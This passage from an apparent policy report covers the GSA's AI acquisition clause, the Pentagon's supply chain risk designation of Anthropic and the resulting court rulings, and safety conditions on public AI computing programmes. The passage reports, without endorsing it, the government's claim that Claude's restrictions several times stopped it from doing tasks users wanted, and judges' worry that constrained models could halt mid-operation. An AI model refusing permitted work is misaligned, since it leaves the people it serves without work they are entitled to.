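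The clause helps somewhat in investigating AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Contractors must give agencies a summary of the system's recorded steps, the sources it retrieved and the models it used. The clause states that this summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". If the product lacks a required feature, the contractor can offer an interim substitute while trying to develop the feature.

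### Did the changes weaken oversight?

The headline of Will's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (2026) quotes Tillipman's response to the removal of most of the "unbiased AI" language, which Tillipman considered unworkable "both technically and contractually". Four civil society groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the Center for Democracy & Technology, had also objected to the language, so industry and its usual critics wanted much the same change.

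Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the final text a "significant improvement" with a stronger foundation for protecting government data. But Anex-Ries warned that officials could still use the duty of objectivity to put political pressure on a supplier. Corynne McSherry of the EFF supported testing for bias but criticised the phrase "unsolicited ideological content" as too vague. Contractors must still provide documents related to the "unbiased AI principles" on request, even though the list of principles has been removed.

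GSA said its revisions reduced duplicate compliance work and made the clause more commercially practical. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw "many improvements" but said several terms could still discourage technology companies from selling to the government.

Most of the changes seem to have removed terms that would have done little for oversight. The government can check a model's safety without a licence to use it for any lawful purpose, and a ban on foreign components would have encouraged false assurances because nobody could have complied with it. Limiting liability for shutdown costs is also defensible, since the Coalition had argued that an integrator could have to pay for the behaviour of a model it did not train. Under the cap, a contractor on a $2 million order would pay at most $500,000 of those costs.

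The exclusion of internal tools is the clearest loss. A consultant might use a chatbot to analyse an agency's files and then deliver an ordinary written report. The June draft could have covered that work because the chatbot processed government data, though the exception for "incidental" use left some doubt. The October clause does not cover it unless the contracting officer says so. Other data protection rules may still apply, but the agency loses the clause's rights to notice and testing.

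The repeated use of "reasonable" and "best" efforts is a smaller loss. These standards excuse a company for faults it could not prevent, which is sensible for language models. They also make a breach harder to prove, because the government must show both that the model failed and that the company did too little. In the enforcement model, this reduces the chance that a detected problem leads to a penalty.

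### How long the clause may last

GSA issued the October text as a class deviation. Its June notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), had left open whether the agency would use a deviation, a rulemaking or both. The clause has no expiry date, as is usual for a deviation, according to Koses's *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (2026).

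GSA put the clause in a memo whose main purpose is to cut purchasing rules. The memo tells officials to minimise regulations that do not rest on a statute or executive order, are not essential to sound procurement, or do not fit the wider overhaul of federal purchasing. GSA can cite Trump's executive order on "woke AI" to support the tests for ideological content. It may have to defend the duty to give notice of weakened guardrails as essential to sound procurement, so that duty could be more vulnerable to removal when the agency writes a permanent rule.

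The formal rulemaking will include another public comment period, and companies can use it to reopen terms they lost in October. GSA had announced no dates by early October, and on 27 November Zava described the rulemaking as still to come. Changes may be hard to follow because GSA does not expect to publish line-by-line comparisons. Koses suggests that the public use AI tools to compare the texts.

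If the deviation were rescinded, contracts that already contain the clause would keep it until the parties amended them or the contracts ended. Adding the clause to older contracts is slower, because the contracting officer decides whether to add it and must normally give the company something in return.

GSA planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule through an update called Refresh 34, scheduled for 6 November 2026. It is unclear whether the agency kept to that date. For companies already on the Schedule, the update matters more than the October deadline, which applied only to new solicitations and contracts.

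The clause could also face a legal challenge. Federal law generally requires agencies to publish a significant purchasing policy for comment at least 60 days before it takes effect. Baker Botts thought GSA's original plan, with 14 days for comment on a blog, might break this rule. The June notice in the Federal Register weakens that objection, because the October clause took effect about four months later. A challenger could still argue that GSA had changed the text too much by October to rely on the June notice.

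Palantir objected more broadly that GSA has no independent authority to issue a governmentwide rule. GSA can answer that its deviation applies only to its own contracting offices and procurements, even though other agencies place orders under the resulting contracts. That also means an agency can buy AI without the clause by negotiating directly with the developer.

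## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over contract terms

Suppliers tried to loosen the conditions the government set in the GSA clause, but in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the government wanted to remove limits set by the supplier. Anthropic would not let the military use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded the right to "any lawful use". When Anthropic refused in February 2026, the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier's products on security grounds. Governments can therefore also use their purchasing power against restrictions on AI. Two courts have since disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully.

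### The limits in Anthropic's terms

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest public account of the facts. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its ordinary ones. They permitted uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The company argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

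These bans were purely contractual and depended mostly on the Pentagon's willingness to honour them. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its policy. It could not see the military's prompts, so the chance of detecting a breach (p in the enforcement model) was very low unless someone told the company.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every usage restriction. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. GSA's March draft for civilian agencies contained a similar licence.

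Under an "any lawful use" term, the law still limits what the military may do, but the supplier cannot add limits of its own. This matters most where the law is permissive or out of date. Suppose an agency may lawfully buy location records from data brokers. The term would let it use Claude to build profiles of millions of Americans from those records, while Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance would probably forbid it. The Pentagon's own lawyers would also usually be the first to decide whether a use was lawful, and outsiders might never learn of a classified use.

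Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei, who had already offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, publicly refused on 26 February.

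At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company, even if it was unrelated to military work. He made the designation formal on 3 March, under two laws. The next day the Pentagon's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

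### What other developers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. According to a leaked memo that the California court describes, Amodei told staff that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal was "safety theater". Amodei runs a direct competitor to OpenAI, so his judgement may be biased. OpenAI and the Pentagon soon amended the deal to add protections.

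The amendment suggests that the Pentagon could tolerate some written protections, although Hegseth's directive required "any lawful use". Protections that restate existing law or describe how the system works are compatible with the directive because they give the supplier no control over lawful uses. The directive also covered any new AI contract with Google or xAI, the other holders of the 2025 awards.

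### The California ruling

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Judge Lin heard its challenge to the designation under Section 3252, an older defence purchasing law, and to the public orders by Trump and Hegseth. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. heard the challenge to the other designation, which was made under a different law, because Congress had given that court exclusive jurisdiction over such challenges.

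Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism. Much of her evidence came from the officials' own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and the Pentagon had written in its internal justification that the risk had grown partly because the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press.

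The government answered that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract term quietly. Lin did not accept this. The restrictions had been in place for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude and gave the company a high security clearance, and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

The security case was also weak. It rested on a four-page memo, dated three days after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements, in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new version before approving it.

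The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and then cited its lack of trust in Anthropic instead. Lin found this distrust hard to reconcile with the government's other actions. Hegseth had considered declaring the company essential to national security, Michael had kept negotiating with it, and agencies later discussed using its new Mythos model for sensitive work.

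Lin also held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government acted. An earlier explanation might have cleared up the misunderstanding about remote access. The ruling did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude, and Lin wrote that the department was free to choose its AI supplier.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The appeals court was less receptive from the start. In April it refused to suspend the second designation while the case went on. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with military supply during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May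 hearing. Every large language model fits that description, so it does not explain why Anthropic should be treated differently.

The court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, which Rao joined, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes both sides at length.

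The case depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate" in the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function. The majority held that this requires no bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic had no remote switch, but it shaped Claude's behaviour whenever it trained a new version, and the Pentagon could not keep using an old version forever.

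The majority also thought the Pentagon had practical grounds for concern. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users wanted. One known case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model; Lin noted that Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. The Pentagon also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports linked this to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

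Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worst-case scenario, in which "overly constrained AI models" shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail. The judges held that the president and the defence secretary must decide how to balance such risks. They also accepted Hegseth's choice of a "clean break" over a slow inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude.

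The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety, but found that the designation resulted from the company's refusal to accept a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not from its advocacy. The majority also excused the lack of advance notice, because the Pentagon sent its evidence on 19 March, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth refused in June to change the decision.

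Henderson read the law more narrowly. The same list of risks includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she took "manipulate" to mean something similarly subversive and deceptive. Anthropic, by contrast, had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. She added that, on the majority's reading, the company that replaced Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She thought Congress had not meant the law to punish a contractor for honestly enforcing restrictions that the government dislikes.

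The majority has a fair textual argument, and commanders have good reason to worry about a tool that stops working, whatever the supplier's motives. But almost every software company changes its product, and many prohibit certain uses. If doing this openly counts as manipulation, the law could apply to much of the industry, and companies would be protected mainly by the secretary's restraint. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, makes a similar complaint about uncertainty for contractors. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words point to different threats.

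Under Henderson's reading, the Pentagon could still protect itself. It could stop buying Claude and could probably write contracts that keep Claude out of sensitive systems. It would lose the public label and a faster way to exclude the company everywhere at once.

### Why the two rulings differ

| Question | California court | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Which law? | Section 3252, from 2010 | The 2018 supply chain security law |
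| Who creates the risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Can Anthropic change Claude? | Not after deployment | Yes, by training new versions |
| Was the lack of advance notice lawful? | No | Yes |
| What happened to the designation? | Struck down | Upheld |

The courts disagreed partly because they applied different laws. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in Section 3252. But the difference in definitions does not explain why the courts reached opposite conclusions about the Pentagon's motive.

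The best evidence for the D.C. Circuit's view is the ultimatum of 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal. Hegseth tied the threatened designation to a contract term and let Anthropic avoid the designation by accepting it. If the company had accepted, the Pentagon probably would not have gone ahead. A later government filing said the Pentagon worried that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that signing would not have prevented the designation. That seems a stretch, because the filing was written months later and described a security concern, not what Hegseth would have done in February.

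Lin's finding is much stronger for the public orders. Anthropic's refusal of a military contract term does not explain why agencies with no military role had to stop using Claude, or why a military contractor could not buy it for unrelated work. The refusal may have started the dispute, and anger at the criticism may have determined how severe the punishment was. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower designation, so it had less reason to consider that possibility.

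### The rehearing petition

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Lin's ruling and earlier cases.

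The petition was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. This is a small sample, and Morse selected the cases because the court reversed. No decision appears to have been public by early December.

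The designation under the 2018 law stands unless a court blocks it, so the Pentagon and its contractors cannot use Claude in the department's systems. Lin's ruling lifted the wider bans, and civilian agencies can buy Claude at a discount through GSA.

### How much leverage the Pentagon had

The Pentagon's contract gave it little leverage over Anthropic. The contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year if spread evenly. Anthropic estimated that the full set of penalties would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, its revenue without the penalties must be at least that large, so the contract made up no more than 5 percent of it and probably much less.

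The threatened penalties were at least 20 times the contract's annual value because they also affected Anthropic's other customers. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue grew between April and June, but Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had already suspended the measures by then.

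Even the larger threat did not change Anthropic's terms, but the same threat could work on other companies. Suppose a developer earns $300 million a year, including $100 million from the Pentagon and $100 million from military contractors. Keeping its restrictions could cost it two thirds of its revenue, and investors might well force it to drop them.

A government that wanted to impose oversight might likewise find that threatening to cancel a $100 million contract doesn't persuade a large developer to accept outside audits of its most valuable models. Threatening the developer's business with all its customers would be more persuasive, but the legal basis would be much weaker. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law, a future defence secretary might also try to designate a developer that refused safety tests, arguing that undetected faults could make its models fail. The law can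 therefore be used to support or oppose restrictions on AI, depending on who is defence secretary.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The Pentagon's best argument is that elected officials and the people they appoint, not vendors, should decide which lawful operations the military carries out. Voters cannot remove a vendor's chief executive, and suppliers with different rules could leave commanders unsure of what their tools will do. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call it in real time to request an exception to a ban. If his account is accurate, the need for such a call would be a serious flaw in a military system.

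Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but argued that a company may decide what it is willing to sell and that the state should not punish it for its safety terms. A supplier often knows its product's failures better than the buyer does. If companies risk exclusion whenever they describe a limit, they will have reason to keep quiet, which would leave the military less informed.

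These principles are compatible as long as the Pentagon can refuse a product with restrictions and the developer can refuse to sell without them. Thayer, who supports the Pentagon, agrees that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Reconciling them is harder when the military already depends on the product and needs months to replace it. A contract could address this by guaranteeing continued service for a fixed transition period and specifying who decides whether a disputed use is allowed.

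Contracts matter so much here because the White House purchasing memos exclude national security systems. A separate presidential memo, issued in June 2026, pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI, calls for deeper partnerships with AI companies, and tells agencies to protect frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). Faster adoption will increase the military's dependence on its suppliers. Protecting models from theft is worthwhile, but it does not let outsiders check how agencies use them.

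### The rule against unconstitutional conditions

Although nobody has a right to a government contract, the government may not require anyone to give up a constitutional right, such as free speech, in exchange for a contract or grant. Without this rule, officials could use money to suppress criticism that they have no power to ban.

In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a case about a rubbish collector who had criticised the Kansas county that had hired him, the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing their contracts in retaliation for speech. Courts must weigh that right against the government's interests as a buyer. Lin thought this balancing test did not apply to Anthropic, because a government-wide ban and a boycott go far beyond a buyer's ordinary powers, but that the company would have won under it anyway.

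The Court has also distinguished between limits on what public money pays for and attempts to control what recipients say elsewhere. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991) it allowed the government to bar clinics from using family-planning grants for abortion counselling, because the rule limited what the funded programme could do. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013) it struck down a requirement that groups receiving money to fight HIV have a policy opposing prostitution, because the requirement made them adopt the government's opinion as their own.

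Most oversight conditions should pass this test. An agency can require outside tests of the model it buys, inspect a subsidised factory or demand notice of a security breach, because these conditions concern what the public is paying for. It could not require a developer to endorse the administration's AI policy or to stop lobbying against it. Public reporting requirements are less certain to pass because they compel a company to speak, but courts generally accept a duty to disclose facts more readily than one to express opinions. The government's "unbiased AI" requirements look safest when they cover only the version an agency buys, and would be much more vulnerable if they extended to what the same developer's chatbot tells private customers.

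Officials can also enforce a lawful condition in an unlawful way. Suppose a developer refuses an audit that its contract requires and complains about it in the press. The agency can end the contract over the refusal, and a clear written term would help it prove that the refusal was the reason. But if the agency also bars the developer from unrelated federal work and officials attack the developer's "arrogance" online, those actions give the developer evidence of retaliation, and a court could strike down the penalty even though the audit requirement was lawful.

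## Safety requirements on publicly funded computing time

Governments also support AI developers and researchers by giving them time on public supercomputers (often called "public compute"). Neither the United States nor Britain appears to have a general rule requiring users of its main public AI computing programme to test their models for safety. The programmes' terms mostly cover publication, lawful use and the security of the machines.

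### How users get computing time

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) connects researchers with computing, data and models from public centres and private companies. The National Science Foundation launched it as a pilot in January 2024 and is now making it permanent. NAIRR has supported more than 800 research projects, according to the foundation.

Applicants write a proposal of up to three pages, explaining their project and calculating how much computing it needs. According to *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026), at least two reviewers assess each proposal, and a committee matches the successful ones to machines. Applicants hear within three months, and successful applicants have a year to use their award. They submit short updates after one and six months and a three-page final report, according to Columbia University's *National Artificial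 Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*.

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) awards computing time in GPU hours (one hour on one AI chip) through separate routes for different users. The Gateway route offers up to 10,000 hours after a light-touch review by an official, according to *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* from UKRI, the national research funding agency. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, is the country's most powerful public computer.

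A larger route, the *AI open access call*, offered between 50,000 and 1.4 million hours per project in 2026. Each applicant reviewed up to five others' proposals, and officials could use a partial lottery to choose among the better ones. Start-ups could instead apply to Sovereign AI, a government investment fund, for up to a million hours each.

### What the US terms require

The NAIRR's six review criteria for research cover the project's fit with the programme, readiness, feasibility and need for the resources, the team's experience, and the size of the request. None of them concerns safety or ethics. The firmest condition is that users must make their results public.

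The NAIRR Pilot has treated safety as a research topic rather than a requirement. Its first call gave priority to projects on "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", such as work on testing models or making them harder to attack. By January 2026 it had six focus areas, and the one closest to safety combined scientific discovery with "AI interpretability, security and trust". Teams studying other subjects did not have to show that their own models were safe.

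The centres that run the machines have their own rules:

- The Texas Advanced Computing Center bans mining cryptocurrency for personal gain and requires users to contact it before they bring in export-controlled data (TACC's *Terms of Use*).
- A National Science Foundation programme that allocates some of the same machines makes lead researchers vet everyone they add to a project (ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy*).
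- NERSC, an Energy Department centre outside the NAIRR pilot, bans military uses.
- Empire AI, a separate research consortium, tells users to follow the ethics policies of their own institutions.

These rules protect the machines and keep out some unwanted uses, but they do not ask whether a finished model is dangerous.

The NAIRR's new operations centre could change this. NSF's solicitation, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), makes the centre responsible for "appropriate security requirements for users, partners, and resources". The San Diego Supercomputer Center won the $35 million, five-year award to run the centre (SDSC (2026)). The solicitation mentions cybersecurity and research security, so the centre may well write rules on hacking and foreign access before it considers testing models.

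### What the UK terms require

The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* for Isambard-AI require users to keep to the project they described, obey British AI law and the EU AI Act where relevant, and comply with export controls. Users may not send malicious software or use the machine for illegal purposes. They must publish useful results and provide information that the university reasonably requests to check compliance. The main terms do not require a safety test, an outside audit or a report on what a model can do.

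Some applicants face ethics questions before they get access, but the questions depend more on the route they apply through than on the size of the award.

| Route | Maximum award | Ethics or safety among the selection criteria? |
|---|---|---|
| UK Gateway | 10,000 GPU hours | No |
| UK open access call, 2026 | 1.4 million GPU hours | Yes, ethics and responsible research |
| UK Sovereign AI start-ups | 1 million GPU hours | No |
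| US NAIRR research awards | Depends on the request and what is available | No |

A start-up could get 100 times as much computing as a Gateway user without having to meet an ethics criterion. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* lists four criteria: strategic relevance, a path to growth, technical quality and need for computing. Start-ups also undergo due diligence and must obey the law.

The ethics criterion in the open access call is fairly weak. Reviewers give each proposal one overall rating of up to five stars. UKRI's *Additional Information* (2026) defines three stars, or "good", as meeting "most of the assessment criteria to an acceptable level", so a proposal with a poor answer on ethics could still earn three stars. A separate pass mark for ethics would fix this, but the reviewers would still be other applicants, who may know little about AI risk.

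Still, the criterion is new. The *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), an early call for university and public-sector researchers, had three criteria, none of them about ethics. Britain added a question about responsible research within about a year, while safety stopped being the NAIRR's main theme.

The grant that paid for Isambard-AI also contains an ethics clause, which requires the University of Bristol and its funder to identify ethical issues in "the Project" and get any necessary approval. The university's *Schedule 1* defines the Project as installing and running the computer and "expressly excludes" the research that users do on it, so the clause does not cover that research. The same document names AI safety research as one of the computer's purposes.

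The ban on commercial use also looks uncertain. The access terms forbid "any commercial use", yet UKRI offers small companies 20,000 hours to develop AI products before they go on sale. Officials may distinguish between developing a product and selling one. If so, the terms should include that distinction, because a company that sees one rule routinely set aside may doubt the others.

The EU's AI Factories offer start-ups and researchers time on European public supercomputers, under a 2024 regulation meant to promote trustworthy AI. Companies that train a model there and sell it in the EU must follow the AI Act, but the Act would apply wherever they trained it. California is still planning its public cluster, CalCompute. A 2025 state law gives a consortium until January 2027 to propose a framework, and no access terms appear to be public yet.

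### More computing, more review

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation based in Oxford, proposed stricter terms before either programme opened. *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (Heim and Anderljung, 2022) recommended attaching more safety duties to larger allocations. *Future of Compute Review* (Heim and Anderljung, 2022) made the same proposal to the British government.

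Small users would describe their plans and sign a code of conduct, and the NAIRR would make spot checks. Large users would follow the US government's AI risk management framework and go through a longer review that covers their publication plans. They might also have to pass an outside audit or let testers try to make the model misbehave. Another option is to give a few dozen researchers early access and pay them for finding flaws.

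The proposal uses computing power as a rough measure of risk. Models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, which gives them more uses, both good and bad. Judging risk by a project's stated purpose is often harder. Heim and Anderljung mention an AI tool for discovering drugs that could also be used to design toxic substances. They suggest setting the thresholds as a fraction of the computing power used to train the leading models, with lower thresholds in fields such as protein folding, where the best models need less.

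Such a threshold would miss projects that start from a model someone else has trained. Removing the safeguards from a downloaded model can take very little computing, so a Gateway-sized award might be enough. GovAI recognises that computing is an incomplete measure and suggests stricter rules for high-risk fields such as health care and biometric identification. Asking applicants whether their project will weaken a model's safeguards would also help, and most could answer in a minute.

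Openness is usually good for science, but publishing a dangerous model lets anyone copy it and remove its safeguards. GovAI recommended that the NAIRR host such models itself, so that researchers could study them through a monitored connection without downloading them. Under the current publication rule, users should make their products public "to the extent possible", which allows for exceptions but does not specify who decides on them.

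### Conditions on users and protection from lobbying

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts for *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025). Davies and Vipra worry that private companies will capture most of the benefit of public computers. They suggest that users might have to publish their findings and share trained models, but could still commercialise the results later. Governments could add safety testing to these conditions, with advice from regulators and standards bodies. Davies and Vipra warn that overly strict rules could deter valuable research, and admit that the details remain underdeveloped.

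The first recommendation is to protect public compute from industry lobbying. Independent bodies with members from universities, civil society and smaller companies would advise on the programme and allocate the computing time. These bodies would publish their criteria and manage conflicts of interest, and officials would have to wait before taking jobs with companies they had dealt with.

Every provider in the NAIRR has a representative on the committee that matches projects to machines, and the providers include Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. One practical reason is that a company donating computing needs to know whether a project will run on its system. Applicants who want only government machines can ask to keep their proposals hidden from private partners. But a researcher who wants to test OpenAI's models using OpenAI's donated credits may have to show the company the plan first.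 An independent committee could approve such projects and tell the provider only what it needs to run them.

### How the price of computing affects safety

Public compute is also a subsidy, and even an unconditional subsidy can change how much developers spend on safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models this as a race in which each developer buys computing at a given price and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning, and more safety work lowers the chance of a disaster that would hurt everyone.

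Let x be the computing a developer spends on performance and y the computing it spends on safety. Its performance P and safety S are

P = B × x^β  
S = A × y^α × P^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the developer is. The exponents α and β set how quickly safety and performance grow with computing. The most important term is θ, which measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance improves. If θ is zero, better performance does not make safety harder to achieve.

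A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. Its chance of not causing a disaster is S / (1 + S), so S = 9 means 90 percent. The winner gets a prize worth 1 if there is no disaster, and every developer suffers a loss if there is one. Each developer chooses the x and y that maximize its expected result after paying for computing, given its rivals' choices.

A higher price leads developers to buy less computing for both safety and capability. This improves safety only if the gain from having less capable systems, which are easier to make safe, is larger than the loss of safety work. If a developer multiplies both kinds of computing by k, its safety changes by a factor of k^(α − θβ). Jensen and colleagues find that, when developers are identical, a higher price raises safety if and only if θ is greater than α/β.

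Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the dividing line is θ = 1. A developer starts with a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster, and a price change leads it to halve or double its computing while keeping the same split. Its chance of avoiding disaster would then be:

| | Half the computing | Same computing | Twice the computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety gets much harder (θ = 2) | 93% | 90% | 86% |
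| Safety gets slightly harder (θ = 0.5) | 88% | 90% | 91% |

A tax on computing would make the race safer in the first case, and a subsidy would do so in the second. The value of θ is unknown, and Jensen and colleagues note that there is far less research on how safety grows with computing than on how performance does.

### Subsidising one developer

The results change if the government can charge one developer less for computing than the others. A small subsidy may reduce safety because the developer uses it to compete harder. But a large enough subsidy can bring the chance of disaster as close to zero as the government likes, because it puts the developer so far ahead that its rivals can hardly compete, and the developer can then use its cheap computing for safety.

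Under the formula for winning, a large lead relieves the pressure because extra performance adds little to the leader's chance of winning, while the leader would still lose the prize in a disaster. If two developers perform equally, one that improves by 10 percent raises its chance of winning from 50 to 52.4 percent. If its performance is already 20 times its rival's, the same improvement raises its chance only from 95.2 to 95.7 percent.

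This is a risky basis for policy. The result depends on a fixed prize, so that the leader gains nothing from better performance except a higher chance of winning. A real company can usually earn more from a better model even without a close rival. The government would also be helping to create a near-monopoly in a powerful technology, and the model leaves out any harm this might cause.

Smaller subsidies are harder to judge. When safety gets much harder as performance improves, helping a weaker developer catch up can push both sides to cut corners. Jensen and colleagues find that it is then better to subsidise the more productive developer, although giving no subsidy can be better still. Subsidising the more careful company can also reduce safety if it is only somewhat more careful than its rivals, because the rivals cut corners to keep up.

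For simplicity, the model also assumes that computing is the only input, that developers know each other's abilities, and that everyone chooses once, with no chance to enter or leave the race. The main findings come from solving many numerical examples, not from mathematical proof. They are more useful for showing what a subsidy's effect depends on than for predicting how large that effect will be.

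### A discount in return for safety work

The case closest to an oversight condition is one in which a developer gets cheaper computing in return for promising a certain level of safety. Jensen and colleagues leave this case to future research, but their equations can illustrate it. Suppose a developer buys 100 units of computing and uses half of them for safety, with θ = 2 and a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster. The government then halves the price on condition that the developer uses three quarters of its computing for safety.

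For the same money, the developer now gets 200 units and uses 150 for safety and 50 for performance. Its performance is unchanged, so it is no worse off in the race if its rivals do not react. Its safety work has tripled, which raises its chance of avoiding disaster to 94 percent. Without the condition, it could have doubled both to 100 units each, and that chance would have been 86 percent.

Checking that a developer spends computing time on safety as promised is difficult. Safety work and performance work run on the same chips, and some training serves both purposes, such as teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably. A developer could label ordinary training as safety research, and the operator of the computer would struggle to prove otherwise. Requiring a test of the finished model would probably be easier than policing how the developer divides its computing time.

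### How large is a public award?

The largest UK award, 1.4 million GPU hours, would run 160 chips for a year. If each chip achieves about 4 × 10^14 operations per second, or roughly 40 percent of its maximum, the award provides about 2 × 10^24 operations. That is slightly less than Google used to train PaLM, a leading language model of 2022.

Leading developers now use far more computing power than the largest UK award provides. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train. That is about 250 times the award, and newer models have probably used more. A project using all 5,448 of Isambard-AI's chips would need about seven years to match Grok 4's training. The NAIRR's newest Nvidia chips at public centres total about 1,360, a quarter as many chips as Isambard-AI has.

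The awards are also small in financial terms. If a GPU hour is worth $2, the largest UK award is worth $2.8 million. That would be unlikely to sway a developer like Anthropic, which put a far larger Pentagon agreement at risk over its terms. Nor could any public programme of this size provide the overwhelming subsidy in the model.

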